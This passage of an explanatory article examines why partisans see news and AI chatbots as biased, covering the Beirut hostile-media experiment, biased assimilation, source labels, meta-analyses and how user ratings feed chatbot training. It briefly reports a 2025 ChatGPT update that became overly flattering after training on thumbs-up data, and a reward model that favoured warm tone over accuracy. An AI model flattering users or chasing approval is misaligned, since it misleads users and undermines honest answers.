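# Why partisans see AI chatbots as biased against their own side

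## Perceived bias, actual slant and why the difference matters for chatbots

People with strong political views often judge political information to be unfair to their own side. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1980s, mostly with news coverage. In one form of it, the hostile media effect, opposing camps each judge the same even-handed coverage to be biased against them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer political questions for many American adults, and researchers have begun to study how Democrats, Republicans and independents judge the answers. Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Perceived bias has a practical effect on chatbots that it lacked with newspaper articles, because companies use people's reactions to a chatbot's answers to train and adjust it. An impression of bias, right or wrong, can therefore change the answers.

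An invented case shows the difficulty. A user asks a chatbot whether the United States should keep the death penalty, and gets this reply:

> People disagree about this for serious reasons. Supporters believe that some murders deserve death and that the state owes victims' families justice. Opponents point out that courts have condemned innocent people and that race affects who receives the sentence. Researchers have not settled whether executions deter murder. Your view will probably depend on how you weigh just punishment against the risk of executing an innocent person.

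A supporter of the death penalty could object that the reply says supporters "believe" while opponents "point out", as though one side had opinions and the other had facts, and that its only sentence on research weakens an argument supporters often use. An opponent could object that the reply treats the death penalty as an open question even though most countries have given it up, and that it leaves out the cost of capital trials. Both readers point to real features of the text, but neither objection establishes how far the reply leans, and complaints from both sides do not establish that it is balanced.

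*Slant* means a tendency of a text, or of a model's answers taken together, to favour one political side. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they use *measured slant*, meaning slant as scored by a stated procedure. They may give the model a political questionnaire, send it matching requests from the two sides, or count and code the arguments in its answers, and these procedures can produce different scores for the same model. *Perceived bias* is a reader's or user's judgment that a text or chatbot unfairly favours a side. A *partisan* is a person with a strong prior commitment to one side of a dispute, whether a party or a cause. Survey researchers usually use the term more loosely. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), includes independents who lean towards a party in its Republican and Democratic groups.

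Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project measured slant in a field audit, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the 2026 midterms. Each participant's account received the same political questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The models weren't told which answers had drawn on memory. Zero on this scale is only what the models rate as neutral, so if both lean the same way, every score shifts in that direction. Comparisons between two answers are more reliable because a shared lean mostly cancels out.

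With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary, but a Democrat and a Republican who ask ChatGPT the same question at home may be judging slightly different texts. To compare their perceptions fairly, an experimenter has to show both of them the same text.

Judging whether an answer is slanted also requires knowing what the user asked for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a voter who wanted help with the Los Angeles mayoral primary and hoped above all to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. That answer was at least partly tactical advice toward the voter's own goal, though it looks like an endorsement when read without her request. A fair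 test of slant would check whether a voter hoping to stop Bass got equally direct help.

### Three claims that need separate tests

People who say bias is "in the eye of the beholder" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The mildest claim, the gap claim, is that opposing partisans rate the bias of the same output differently. The difference between the two sides' average ratings is the *perception gap*. Researchers can test the claim without knowing a text's true slant, by showing the same text to both groups. A gap too large to be explained by chance supports the claim, while near-identical averages in a large sample count against it.

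The stronger hostility claim is that each side sees the output as tilted against itself. For this to be true of a text, Democrats must on average place it on the Republican side of the midpoint, and Republicans must on average place it on the Democratic side. If both groups think the text leans left but Republicans think it leans further left, the gap claim is true of that text and the hostility claim is not. When the hostility claim is true, at least one group is wrong about the direction, whatever the text's actual slant.

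The independence claim, that perceived bias does not depend on slant at all, is much stronger. To test it, a researcher has to vary the slant of the answers and check whether ratings of bias change with it. If the same kind of reader sees more bias in a lopsided answer than in a balanced one, the claim is false. Supporting the claim is harder. Ratings would have to stay flat across a wide range of slant, since flat ratings of answers that barely differ prove little, and the sample would have to be large enough to detect a modest effect. Random errors in the slant scores also make the link with perception look weaker than it is.

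A toy model shows how the claims fit together. Let S be the slant of an answer and P a reader's rating of it, both on the Princeton scale from −3 to +3. Suppose that

- Democrats' average rating is P = bS + h
- Republicans' average rating is P = bS − h

Ratings move by b when the slant moves by one point, and loyalty shifts each side's ratings by h toward the verdict "this favours the other side". The perception gap is then 2h, whatever the slant. The gap claim is that h is not zero. The hostility claim holds when h is positive and b times the size of the slant is less than h. The independence claim is that b is zero. With invented values of b = 0.5 and h = 1, the ratings are as follows.

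| Slant of the answer | Democrats' average rating | Republicans' average rating | Does each side see it as hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (strongly favours Democrats) | −0.5 | −2.5 | No, both say it favours Democrats |
| 0 (balanced) | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| +3 (strongly favours Republicans) | +2.5 | +0.5 | No, both say it favours Republicans |

The gap is two points in every row, so a study that reported only the gap could not show whether perception tracks slant. It does in this example, because if b were zero, all three rows would read +1 and −1. Real groups are less regular, since one side may be more sensitive to slant than the other or feel no hostility at all. But the model shows why a large gap, or even mutual hostility toward a balanced text, is not evidence for the independence claim.

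The size of b matters to developers because it determines how much ratings can tell them about slant. If b is well above zero, ratings carry information about slant, but developers have to separate it from the effect of users' loyalties. For example, if 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans rate the balanced answer in the table, their average is +0.2, a slight apparent lean toward Republicans that comes entirely from who was rating. If b is zero, no reweighting of the ratings will reveal slant.

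### How a user's judgment reaches the developer

Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, exposes the model to whatever political leanings the writing contains. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Simon Willison quotes an outline of the next stage from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which says it fine-tunes the pre-trained model on ideal responses, including some that humans wrote. Someone therefore has to decide what an ideal response is, including for questions about political issues such as the death penalty.

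The next stage is *feedback-based training*, in which developers adjust the model to produce more of the answers that people rate highly. In the standard version, a company pays raters to compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Since no company can pay people to read every answer produced in training, engineers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer the raters would prefer, and use it to score the answers. Companies usually give paid raters written guidelines on what to look for, but raters also have their own politics, and the impression that an answer is biased can decide a close choice.

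Ordinary users give feedback later in the process, without guidelines. Before a wide release, OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their usage patterns. In April 2025 the company also used thumbs data as a reward signal in training, but it soon withdrew that update because the model had become too flattering. A thumbs-down doesn't record why a user disliked an answer, so OpenAI can't tell from the rating alone whether the user thought the answer was politically slanted or too long.

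Other developers have tried similar signals, with uneven results. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model in public use, whose engineers trained small models to predict user reactions such as giving a thumbs-up, sending an emoji or asking for a new answer. They ended up relying on two predictions, that the user would give a thumbs-up and that the user would continue the chat, to choose among candidate responses when assembling training data. They left open how best to use such signals in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns directly from scores by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes work with Meta AI, the chatbot of Facebook's parent company, in which researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations, a tenth of which had drawn a "love" reaction. The reward model gave high scores to warm, encouraging farewells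 and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers judged it useful only for tone and style.

Developers can also mine users' replies, such as requests for clarification. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of such replies improves a model. It helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on longer, harder ones. None of these three studies looked at politics, but they suggest that users' approval reflects several things, of which accuracy can be a small part.

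Complaints and public pressure, such as a widely shared post, a critical article or a letter from a senator, reach people at the company, who decide whether to act. They may rewrite the guidelines for raters, add training examples, or change the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before each conversation, which alters its behaviour without retraining. Such complaints can be well founded. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, recounts that users of the April 2025 update complained that the model was obsequious. They were right, and the company's own evaluations had missed the fault. Users of any party can recognise flattery, however, whereas people who complain about political slant have a stake in the matter.

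### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Estimates of how many people in the United States use chatbots for political information range from 8% of adults to about half, depending mostly on the question asked. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the 8% figure, from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026 that asked only about that year's elections. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) reports a May poll of registered voters in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots.

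Broader questions produce much higher numbers. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, so about 44% do at least sometimes. The most common purpose was checking a claim, at 24%, while 8% wanted material to win an argument. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), conducted in July and August, asked how often people get information about the government from various sources. For chatbots, 11% of adults said daily, another 11% at least weekly and 27% less often. The total, 49%, was up from 30% two years earlier.

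The higher figures, from Verasight and AP-NORC, probably include many people who asked a chatbot about politics only once or twice. Gottfried and colleagues found in February that 49% of adults use chatbots for any purpose and only 13% use them to get news, so the higher figures, taken at face value, would mean that nearly every chatbot user asks about politics. The 22% who told AP-NORC that they get government information from chatbots at least weekly is a better guide to regular use. Counts of chatbot users also miss people who see AI-written political text without asking for it. In the February survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results. In the United Kingdom, one in five adults used a chatbot or AI search service to find information about elections there in 2026, according to the newsletter Anchor Change.

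In the February survey, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots. American chatbot users as a whole are therefore not lopsided in the way the 60-to-40 example assumed, but the users of a particular chatbot, or the smaller number who rate its answers, may be.

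## The 1985 Stanford experiment on coverage of the Beirut massacre

Three Stanford psychologists, Vallone, Ross and Lepper, showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same recordings of American television news, and each group judged the news to be biased in favour of the other side. Their paper, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), is the best-known evidence of this effect. The recordings covered a massacre in September 1982, when Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Palestinian refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila after Israeli troops had moved into West Beirut. Much of the coverage dealt with how far Israel was responsible.

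### Earlier attempts during the 1980 election

The researchers had started with the presidential race between Jimmy Carter, Ronald Reagan and the independent John Anderson. *Time* magazine had printed two letters about the same article on Reagan. One reader called it a "slick hatchet job", and the other asked why the magazine didn't simply endorse him. Such letters are weak evidence, partly because satisfied readers seldom write in, so the researchers telephoned 160 registered voters three days before the election.

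Two thirds of the voters (66%) said the media had generally been fair. Among those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it worked against their own candidate: 83% of these Carter supporters said the bias favoured Reagan, and 96% of these Reagan supporters said it favoured Carter. So at most three in ten of the voters saw the coverage as hostile to their side. The voters had also not all seen the same coverage, and those who called it fair may have mostly read and watched outlets friendly to their candidate.

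To remove that problem, the researchers ran several small studies after the election in which Carter and Reagan supporters rated specific newspaper and magazine articles. They found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few participants felt strongly about either candidate, and most had lost interest in the election. Vallone and colleagues concluded that the effect would not always appear, and that they needed an issue that inspired stronger and more lasting loyalties. The result also somewhat reassured them that their questions did not produce the effect automatically.

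These null results matter for chatbots because many people who rate political answers may resemble the lukewarm voters of 1980 more than committed activists. These raters may not disagree as sharply as the students in the Beirut experiment did.

### What the students watched and how they rated it

Within six weeks of the massacre, the researchers recruited 144 Stanford students, some from introductory psychology classes and others from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. Of these, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab, and 49 as having mixed or neutral feelings. Before they saw any of the recordings, the pro-Israeli students on average assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, while the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%.

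The students watched six segments from ABC, CBS and NBC, 36 minutes in all, which the networks had broadcast over ten days. The researchers picked these segments because they had the most detail and the most film footage. Most students watched in groups of six to twelve that mixed the two camps with neutrals, and in general neither the students nor the experimenter knew who held which view. A questionnaire followed, with these average answers:

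| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel (1 = strongly biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = strongly biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Standards applied to Israel compared with other countries (1 = higher, 7 = lower) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Attention to Israel's role (1 = too much, 9 = not enough) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Personal views of the editors (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
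| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

On overall treatment, the two camps' averages fall on opposite sides of the fair point, with each camp, on average, seeing the coverage as biased against its own side. The perception gap is 3.8 points, nearly half the length of the scale, and far too large to be due to chance even with only 27 students in the pro-Arab group. Each camp also thought the personal opinions of the programmes' editors were opposed to its own.

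### Whether the coverage was balanced

Vallone and colleagues did not measure the slant of the broadcasts. They said they had no objective standard of fairness and left the content analysis to others. At least one camp was wrong about the direction of the bias, but the ratings cannot show which. Later definitions of the hostile media effect usually specify that the coverage is even-handed, which is only an assumption for the original experiment.

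At first glance, the neutral students' ratings seem to show that the pro-Israeli students were right. Their average of 3.8 was on the anti-Israel side of fair, and they were closer to the pro-Israeli students than to the pro-Arab students on every measure. The chapter on the hostile media effect in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* leaves this out when it says neutral viewers found the coverage relatively balanced.

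The researchers gave two reasons for not treating the neutral students as an unbiased standard. First, American opinion generally favoured Israel at the time, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realising it. Second, only the neutrals who knew little about the conflict shared the pro-Israeli students' view of the coverage. Those who knew about as much as a typical partisan gave ratings midway between the two sides.

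Another way to estimate the slant would be to take the midpoint between the two camps' ratings. That gives 4.8, almost exactly fair, but it assumes that loyalty pushes both sides equally far from the truth, and nothing in the data supports that. A developer who treated the average of Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of a chatbot as its slant would be making the same assumption.

Nor can the experiment test the independence claim, since every student saw the same tape.

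### Different standards and different perceptions

Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. In one, partisans agree about what a programme contained but judge its fairness by different standards. Over the years, they readily accept facts that suit them and examine unwelcome ones harshly, so they come to believe that most of the reliable evidence supports their side. A news programme can present only a small sample of that evidence. If the sample looks more evenly divided than they believe the whole to be, they conclude that someone has distorted it.

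Suppose one viewer believes 80% of the sound evidence counts against Israel, another believes 80% of it counts in Israel's favour, and a programme gives each side equal time. Even if both viewers agree that the split was 50–50, each will complain that their own side got 30 percentage points less of the coverage than it deserved.

In the other mechanism, partisans disagree about what the programme contained. The pro-Arab students recalled 42% of the references to Israel as favourable and 26% as unfavourable, whereas the pro-Israeli students recalled 16% as favourable and 57% as unfavourable. The researchers doubted that the two groups were only labelling the same remarks differently, because of how they expected the coverage to affect other people. The pro-Israeli students thought that 68% of neutral viewers would turn more against Israel after watching, while the pro-Arab students put the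 figure at 37%. Partisans would surely prefer to think that undecided viewers would come round to their side, so predicting the opposite suggests that they really did perceive the material as hostile.

The researchers compared this with an older study of football supporters. *They Saw a Game* (Hastorf and Cantril, 1954) examined reactions to a rough 1951 match between Dartmouth and Princeton, in which Princeton's star player broke his nose and a Dartmouth player broke his leg. Hastorf and Cantril showed the same film to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students, who noted every rule violation they saw. Princeton students counted an average of 9.8 violations by the Dartmouth team, while Dartmouth students counted 4.3. Their counts for the Princeton team were nearly identical, at 4.2 and 4.4 respectively. Loyalty had a large effect on only one of the two counts, so even in this famous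 case the supporters did not simply see whatever they wished.

Norris E. Williamson, a Dartmouth alumnus from the class of 1926, was planning to show the film to fellow alumni in Denver. He had heard about his team's offences but could not find them when he watched it. He sent the college a telegram saying that the film showed "considerable cutting of important part" and asking for the missing piece. Dartmouth's Rauner Library (2024) has the original telegram. Williamson assumed that someone had tampered with the film and did not consider that he and the Princeton students might have seen the same footage differently.

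The football supporters tended to think their own team had been wronged, whereas the Beirut viewers thought the coverage portrayed their side as the villain. The Beirut viewers' perception is harder to explain.

### Comparing viewers who recalled the same content

If partisans remember the same programmes differently, that might explain their whole disagreement about fairness. To test this, the researchers used analysis of covariance, a statistical method that compares groups after adjusting for another variable. Here it estimated how pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students would rate the coverage if both had reported the same mix of favourable and unfavourable content. If memory explained the whole disagreement, the two groups' adjusted ratings would be about the same.

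The gap between the two sides' overall bias ratings remained highly significant after the adjustment, as did the gaps in their ratings of the standards applied to Israel, the attention to its role and the strength of the case on each side. Vallone and colleagues concluded that standards and perceptions contribute separately to the effect.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the method allows. The students gave rough percentages from memory, and adjusting for a measure with a lot of random error removes only part of the influence of what it measures. Some of the remaining gap may therefore reflect differences in what the students perceived. The order of events is also uncertain, since a student who had already decided that the programme was hostile might then have recalled fewer friendly remarks. The researchers did not report how much of the 3.8-point gap came from each mechanism,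 and later experimenters have tested the mechanisms against each other with stricter methods.

If two users disagree about how many arguments a chatbot gave each side, counting them could at least show who is mistaken. But a count will not settle the dispute when both users agree that the answer gave three arguments for each side and disagree about whether that is fair.

### Why better-informed students saw more bias

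Before watching, the students rated their own knowledge of the massacre and its background. In both camps, those who considered themselves better informed saw more bias against their side. The correlation was 0.31 among the pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among the pro-Arab students, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers also used a 16-question quiz to measure knowledge directly, but they ran into disputes over which answers were correct, so they gave the results little weight. The quiz results showed the same pattern, with generally weaker statistical support.

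Vallone and colleagues explained the pattern by arguing that someone who has read widely about a conflict can name the facts, causes and arguments that a short report left out. A committed person will especially notice omissions that hurt their own side. A less informed supporter has fewer specific things to complain about.

Alternatively, people who care more about the conflict may both read more and feel more aggrieved. Self-rated knowledge and emotional involvement had a correlation of 0.74 in this sample, so the researchers could not fully separate them. Knowledge was consistently the better predictor of perceived bias, which suggests that it was not just a proxy for emotion. But the experiment did not vary anyone's knowledge, so it cannot show that learning more about the conflict would have made a student see more bias. The result still gives developers a reason to be cautious about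 recruiting well-informed partisans to judge political answers. Such raters may catch omissions that others miss, but they may also disagree with each other more.

### Confirmation bias and naive realism

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to search for, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. The Beirut result seems at first to be an exception, because partisans usually find support in ambiguous material but saw this coverage as biased against them. The psychologist Robert Abelson pointed this out to the researchers and encouraged them to investigate.

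Two of the three researchers, Ross and Lepper, had worked on the standard experiment showing that partisans find support for their views in mixed evidence. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper selected 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment from a larger group of Stanford students. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The experimenters varied which research method was paired with which conclusion. The students then rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8.

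Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 1.5 on average and the one that found none −1.6. Opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. Students on both sides noticed obvious weaknesses in the research but tended to hold them against a study only when they disliked its conclusion. The tendency to accept evidence one agrees with and find fault with the rest is called *biased assimilation*. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) later found that people also spend longer examining arguments that conflict with their beliefs and put more effort into refuting them.

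The 1979 experiment is also famous for a more disputed finding, that reading mixed evidence drove the two camps further apart. Supporters of the death penalty reported becoming more favourable to it, and opponents more hostile. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found very similar ratings of the studies and reported changes of opinion. But the original experiment had no control group, so in the same project they also randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against. Both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), had already found that polarization after mixed evidence is real but infrequent, and Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that it can occur even when people evaluate the evidence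 without bias.

The Beirut result can be explained without polarization, using only the part of the 1979 findings that has held up, that partisans judge the quality of evidence partly by its conclusion. A person who does this for years ends up with what seems an overwhelming case for one side. The capital punishment students could accept one study and dismiss the other, but the Beirut students were judging someone else's summary of a whole dispute. A summary that gives weight to both sides will look wrong to anyone who believes that nearly all the good evidence is on one side. On this account, confirmation bias shapes viewers' idea of the truth before the programme begins, and they perceive hostility when they compare the programme with that idea.

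Confirmation bias explains the differences in recall less well, because partisans who simply found support wherever they looked should have remembered the coverage as friendly. Vallone and colleagues claimed only that confirmation bias was part of the cause. They suggested that people may pay more attention when their side is under attack, or may remember attacks better because nobody on the programme answered them forcefully enough. People who already expect the media to be hostile may also find that expectation confirmed. In later experiments, partisans were more likely to see hostility in a newspaper article than in a student's essay, which suggests that the size of the audience matters too.

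Ross and his colleagues later placed the effect within a broader idea that they called *naive realism*, the belief that one sees the world as it is. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) explain that people with this belief expect any reasonable person who has the same information to agree with them, and infer that anyone who disagrees is uninformed, biased or peculiar in some way. To a partisan who thinks the facts clearly support their side, a journalist who presents those facts as mixed therefore seems to favour the other side.

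People find it hard to notice this in themselves because, when they examine a judgment, they usually find good reasons for it and no sign of the bias that may have shaped it. In an essay quoted in Daily Nous' *Lessons on Disagreement from a Psychologist of Human Error*, Ross compared the problem to a stick in water, which looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. He admitted that he accepted the right of athletes who knelt during the national anthem to define what their gesture meant, but did not extend the same right to protesters whose politics he disliked.

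If Ross and his colleagues are right, most partisans who call a news report or a chatbot's answer biased are sincere, and asking them to set their politics aside may not help much. A sincere complaint also does not show that the material failed to persuade. In an experiment that Coppock describes in *Persuasion in Polarized America*, an opinion piece by the Republican senator Rand Paul raised support for a flat tax by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale among Republicans and by 0.54 among Democrats. Coppock argues more broadly that people often dislike a message from the other side and still move towards it, which ratings of its fairness would not reveal.

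## The same text labelled as a newspaper article, a student essay or the work of a machine

Partisans see much less hostility in a text when they think a student wrote it than when they think it came from a newspaper. Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, showed this with people on both sides of the dispute over genetically modified food. Everyone read the same information, but the experimenters told some readers it was a news story and others it was a student essay. Each camp thought the news story was biased against its own side. With the essay, this hostile media effect disappeared, and on some measures each camp thought the text favoured its own view.

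According to *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*, a press release from the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences, the supporters of GM food were scientists who favoured biotechnology and the opponents were members of a food cooperative. Neutral readers called the article fair and balanced. This is better evidence of even-handedness than there was for the Beirut broadcasts, although it is not a measurement of slant. Scientists and cooperative members differ in many ways besides their views on GM food, and some of those differences may have affected how they read the article, but they cannot explain the effect of the label because the experimenters assigned it at random.

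Experiments on the hostile media effect use different rating scales. To compare them, Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, converted each result to a common measure, Hedges' g:

g = (difference between the two camps' average ratings ÷ standard deviation within the camps) × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

The standard deviation measures how much ratings vary among people in the same camp. N is the number of people, and the last factor slightly shrinks results from small samples. A positive g means that each camp finds the text more hostile to its own side than the other camp thinks it is, and a negative g means that each camp finds it friendlier. For the GM food text, g was 0.81 with the news label and 0.12 with the essay label. Each figure could be off by about a third of a standard deviation in either direction, so the essay result is indistinguishable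 from zero.

### Whether the author or the audience matters

A newspaper article and a student essay differ in both author and audience size. Gunther and Schmitt suspected that audience size mattered more, because people judged the text differently when considering its influence on a broad audience than when considering its influence on themselves.

Gunther and Liebhart tried to separate the two factors in 2006, again with GM food. They varied whether the author was a journalist or a college student, and whether the text had a large or a small audience. According to *Algorithmic or Human Source?* (Jia and Liu, 2021), people perceived more hostility when the author was a journalist rather than a student, and when the audience was large rather than small.

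Krismer took two comparisons from this experiment. Each covers 314 readers, probably the same people divided by a different factor each time. The thesis also includes Brubaker's 2012 dissertation on hostile media perceptions online. The table gives g for each experiment, using Krismer's judgment of which labels implied a wide audience.

| Experiment | Wide audience | Small audience |
|---|---|---|
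| Gunther and Schmitt, 2004 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Gunther and Liebhart, 2006, first comparison | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Gunther and Liebhart, 2006, second comparison | 0.55 | −0.16 |
| Brubaker, 2012 | 0.52 | 0.55 and 0.50 |

The Wisconsin experiments clearly support the audience explanation, but Brubaker found practically the same gap whatever the audience. Across all the experiments in the thesis, the average effect size (g) was 0.71 for wide audiences and 0.20 for small ones. This difference fell just short of significance (p = .07) after Krismer corrected for having run several tests, and only five of the 46 results involved a small audience. The support for the audience explanation in these data comes from one research group and one issue, so it is weaker than the 2004 result suggests.

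*The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* describes three more studies. In 2009, Gunther, Miller and Liebhart found that partisans judged a national newspaper less favourably than a regional one. A later experiment found that audience size did not affect the judgements of people without a strong view, or of partisans reading something slanted in their favour. Huge and Glynn found that perceptions of hostile coverage weakened during an election campaign as the race became less competitive. Supporters who expect to win have less reason to worry about what other voters read.

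The usual explanation is that people read student essays and newspaper articles with different motives. Someone reading a student's essay mainly wants to protect their own opinion, so they notice whatever supports it. Someone reading a national newspaper also thinks about how the article will affect other people. Psychologists have found that people expect others to be more easily swayed by the media than they are themselves, a tendency known as the *third-person effect*. A committed opponent of GM food therefore worries about a paragraph on its benefits in a newspaper with a million readers, but not in an essay that only a teacher will read.

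This explanation would reconcile the hostile media effect with biased assimilation, because the same partisan could show either, depending on who else they think is reading.

### Recall, categorisation and standards

The experimenters also used the GM food dispute to ask what goes on in a partisan's mind while reading. They tested Vallone and colleagues' idea of different standards against two more specific versions of their other idea, that partisans perceive different content:

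- *Selective recall:* partisans remember more of the content that hurts their side.
- *Selective categorisation:* partisans remember the same content but disagree about which side it helps.
- *Different standards:* partisans agree about the content and whom it helps, but not about what would be fair.

Suppose an article includes the sentence "Regulators have approved the crop, although some scientists want longer trials." Under selective recall, a supporter of GM food remembers the call for longer trials and an opponent remembers the approval. Under selective categorisation, both remember the whole sentence, but the supporter classes it as unfavourable to GM food and the opponent classes it as favourable. Under different standards, they agree that the sentence is mixed, but the supporter thinks a fair article would have left out the scientists' doubts because the evidence doesn't justify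 them.

The student essay allows a stricter test of explanations for the hostile media effect. The cause should be present when people think they are reading news, and weaker or absent when they think they are reading an essay. Early studies, including the Beirut experiment, had found evidence for the different standards explanation. According to the handbook, selective categorisation had the most support in the stricter tests, by Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart in 2004, Gunther and Liebhart in 2006 and Reid in 2012.

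The different-standards explanation does not easily account for why the effect disappeared when the text was labelled as a student essay. A person who thinks only one side deserves a hearing should object to a balanced essay too. People might hold newspapers to a higher standard than students, but that version of the explanation is harder to distinguish from selective categorisation, because in both cases the label changes how the reader treats the same sentence.

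*Social judgment theory*, an older account of how people respond to messages, suggests why categories might shift. Each person has a range of positions they accept, a range they reject, and a range in between on which they are uncommitted. McLeod et al. (2017), in *Thinking about the media*, explain that people tend to see a message in the acceptable range as closer to their own view than it is, and a message in the rejected range as further away. Strong involvement narrows the range of acceptable positions. According to the Wisconsin group, a large audience widens the range of rejected ones, so people see an attack in a neutral sentence that they would not have objected to in an essay.

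This makes it harder to measure a chatbot's slant by counting its arguments. Someone has to decide which side each sentence helps, and partisans seem to differ most on that judgment. If a developer asks Democrats and Republicans to code the same answers, the two groups may produce different counts even when everyone has read every sentence carefully.

### When both sides agree which way a text leans

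Much political writing leans one way, and partisans often recognise it. Gunther, Christen, Liebhart and Chia (2001) introduced the term *relative hostile media effect* in a study of coverage of experiments on primates. It describes cases in which opposing partisans agree which way a text leans, but the side it leans against sees more bias than the side it favours. Such cases support the gap claim but not the hostility claim. Both sides may be right about which way the text leans, but at least one must be wrong about how far, since they disagree.

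Even dry material can produce such a gap. *Is Bad News Biased?* (2020) points out that partisans may see bias in plain reports of opinion polls, which lack the storytelling that usually provokes complaints. Krismer's thesis includes four results for poll reports, with g between 0.20 and 0.64, and in all four both camps saw bias in the same direction.

Krismer sorted the experiments by where the two camps' average ratings fell, without judging whether each text was neutral. An effect counted as absolute, the original form, if the averages fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, and as relative if they fell on the same side. The average effect size (g) was 0.83 for absolute effects and 0.35 for relative ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction.

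The sorting method would tend to produce such a difference anyway, because large gaps are more likely than small ones to straddle the midpoint and so fall into the absolute group. The figures therefore don't show that partisans disagree more about balanced texts than about slanted ones.

### The average size of the effect

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found average effects of similar size. Hansen and Kim (2011) combined 34 studies and found a correlation of r = .296 between which side people were on and how they rated the bias. Krismer preregistered the later analysis, setting out its methods in advance, and combined 46 effects from 23 studies into an average g of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93).

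The two measures can be compared by converting the correlation into standard deviations. For groups of equal size, a correlation of r corresponds to a difference of 2r / √(1 − r²) standard deviations, so Hansen and Kim's result is equivalent to about 0.62. If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.67 means that two people picked at random, one from each camp, will disagree in the hostile direction about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

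The Beirut experiment had an effect size (g) of 2.24, the largest in Krismer's data, which corresponds to about 94%. It found a gap of 3.8 points on a nine-point scale, where an average effect would have produced a gap of about 1.1. It is the most famous experiment, and anyone who takes it as typical will expect much more disagreement than most studies have found.

Krismer criticised the earlier analysis on several grounds:

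- Hansen and Kim combined experiments, in which everyone saw the same text, with surveys about news coverage in general. In a survey, the two camps may be thinking of different coverage.
- Some of their studies measured only how much bias people saw, without asking which side it favoured, so the results could not show that people saw it as hostile to themselves.
- They gave small and large studies equal weight when testing what made the effect stronger or weaker, and did not report a standard mathematical adjustment for averaging correlations.

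Krismer excluded 22 of the 34 earlier studies, some for these reasons and others because they lacked necessary figures or did not turn up in the search. The similar averages are reassuring, but they are not fully independent because the other 12 studies appear in both analyses.

The effect also varied widely between experiments, so the average of 0.67 is a poor guide to the effect for any particular text, issue or group of readers. Forty of the 46 effects were positive, five were negative and one was zero. In one negative result, from a 2012 study by Chia and Cenite, each camp saw the coverage as significantly friendlier to itself than the other camp did. Chance in choosing participants accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the results, while differences between studies accounted for about 80%.

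The year of publication was the only factor Krismer tested that clearly made a difference. The effect fell by about 0.06 a year, which can't have continued for long, since a decade at that rate would remove 0.6, nearly the size of the average effect. The Beirut experiment is far earlier than any other study in the data and has the largest effect, so it probably makes the decline look steeper. Several later entries are dissertations, two of which found little or nothing, whereas earlier null results may not have been published. Krismer found no statistical sign that journals had favoured positive results, but warned that the tests for this are hard to interpret here because many of the effects were not the main findings of the original papers.

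### Whether the effect needs strong commitment

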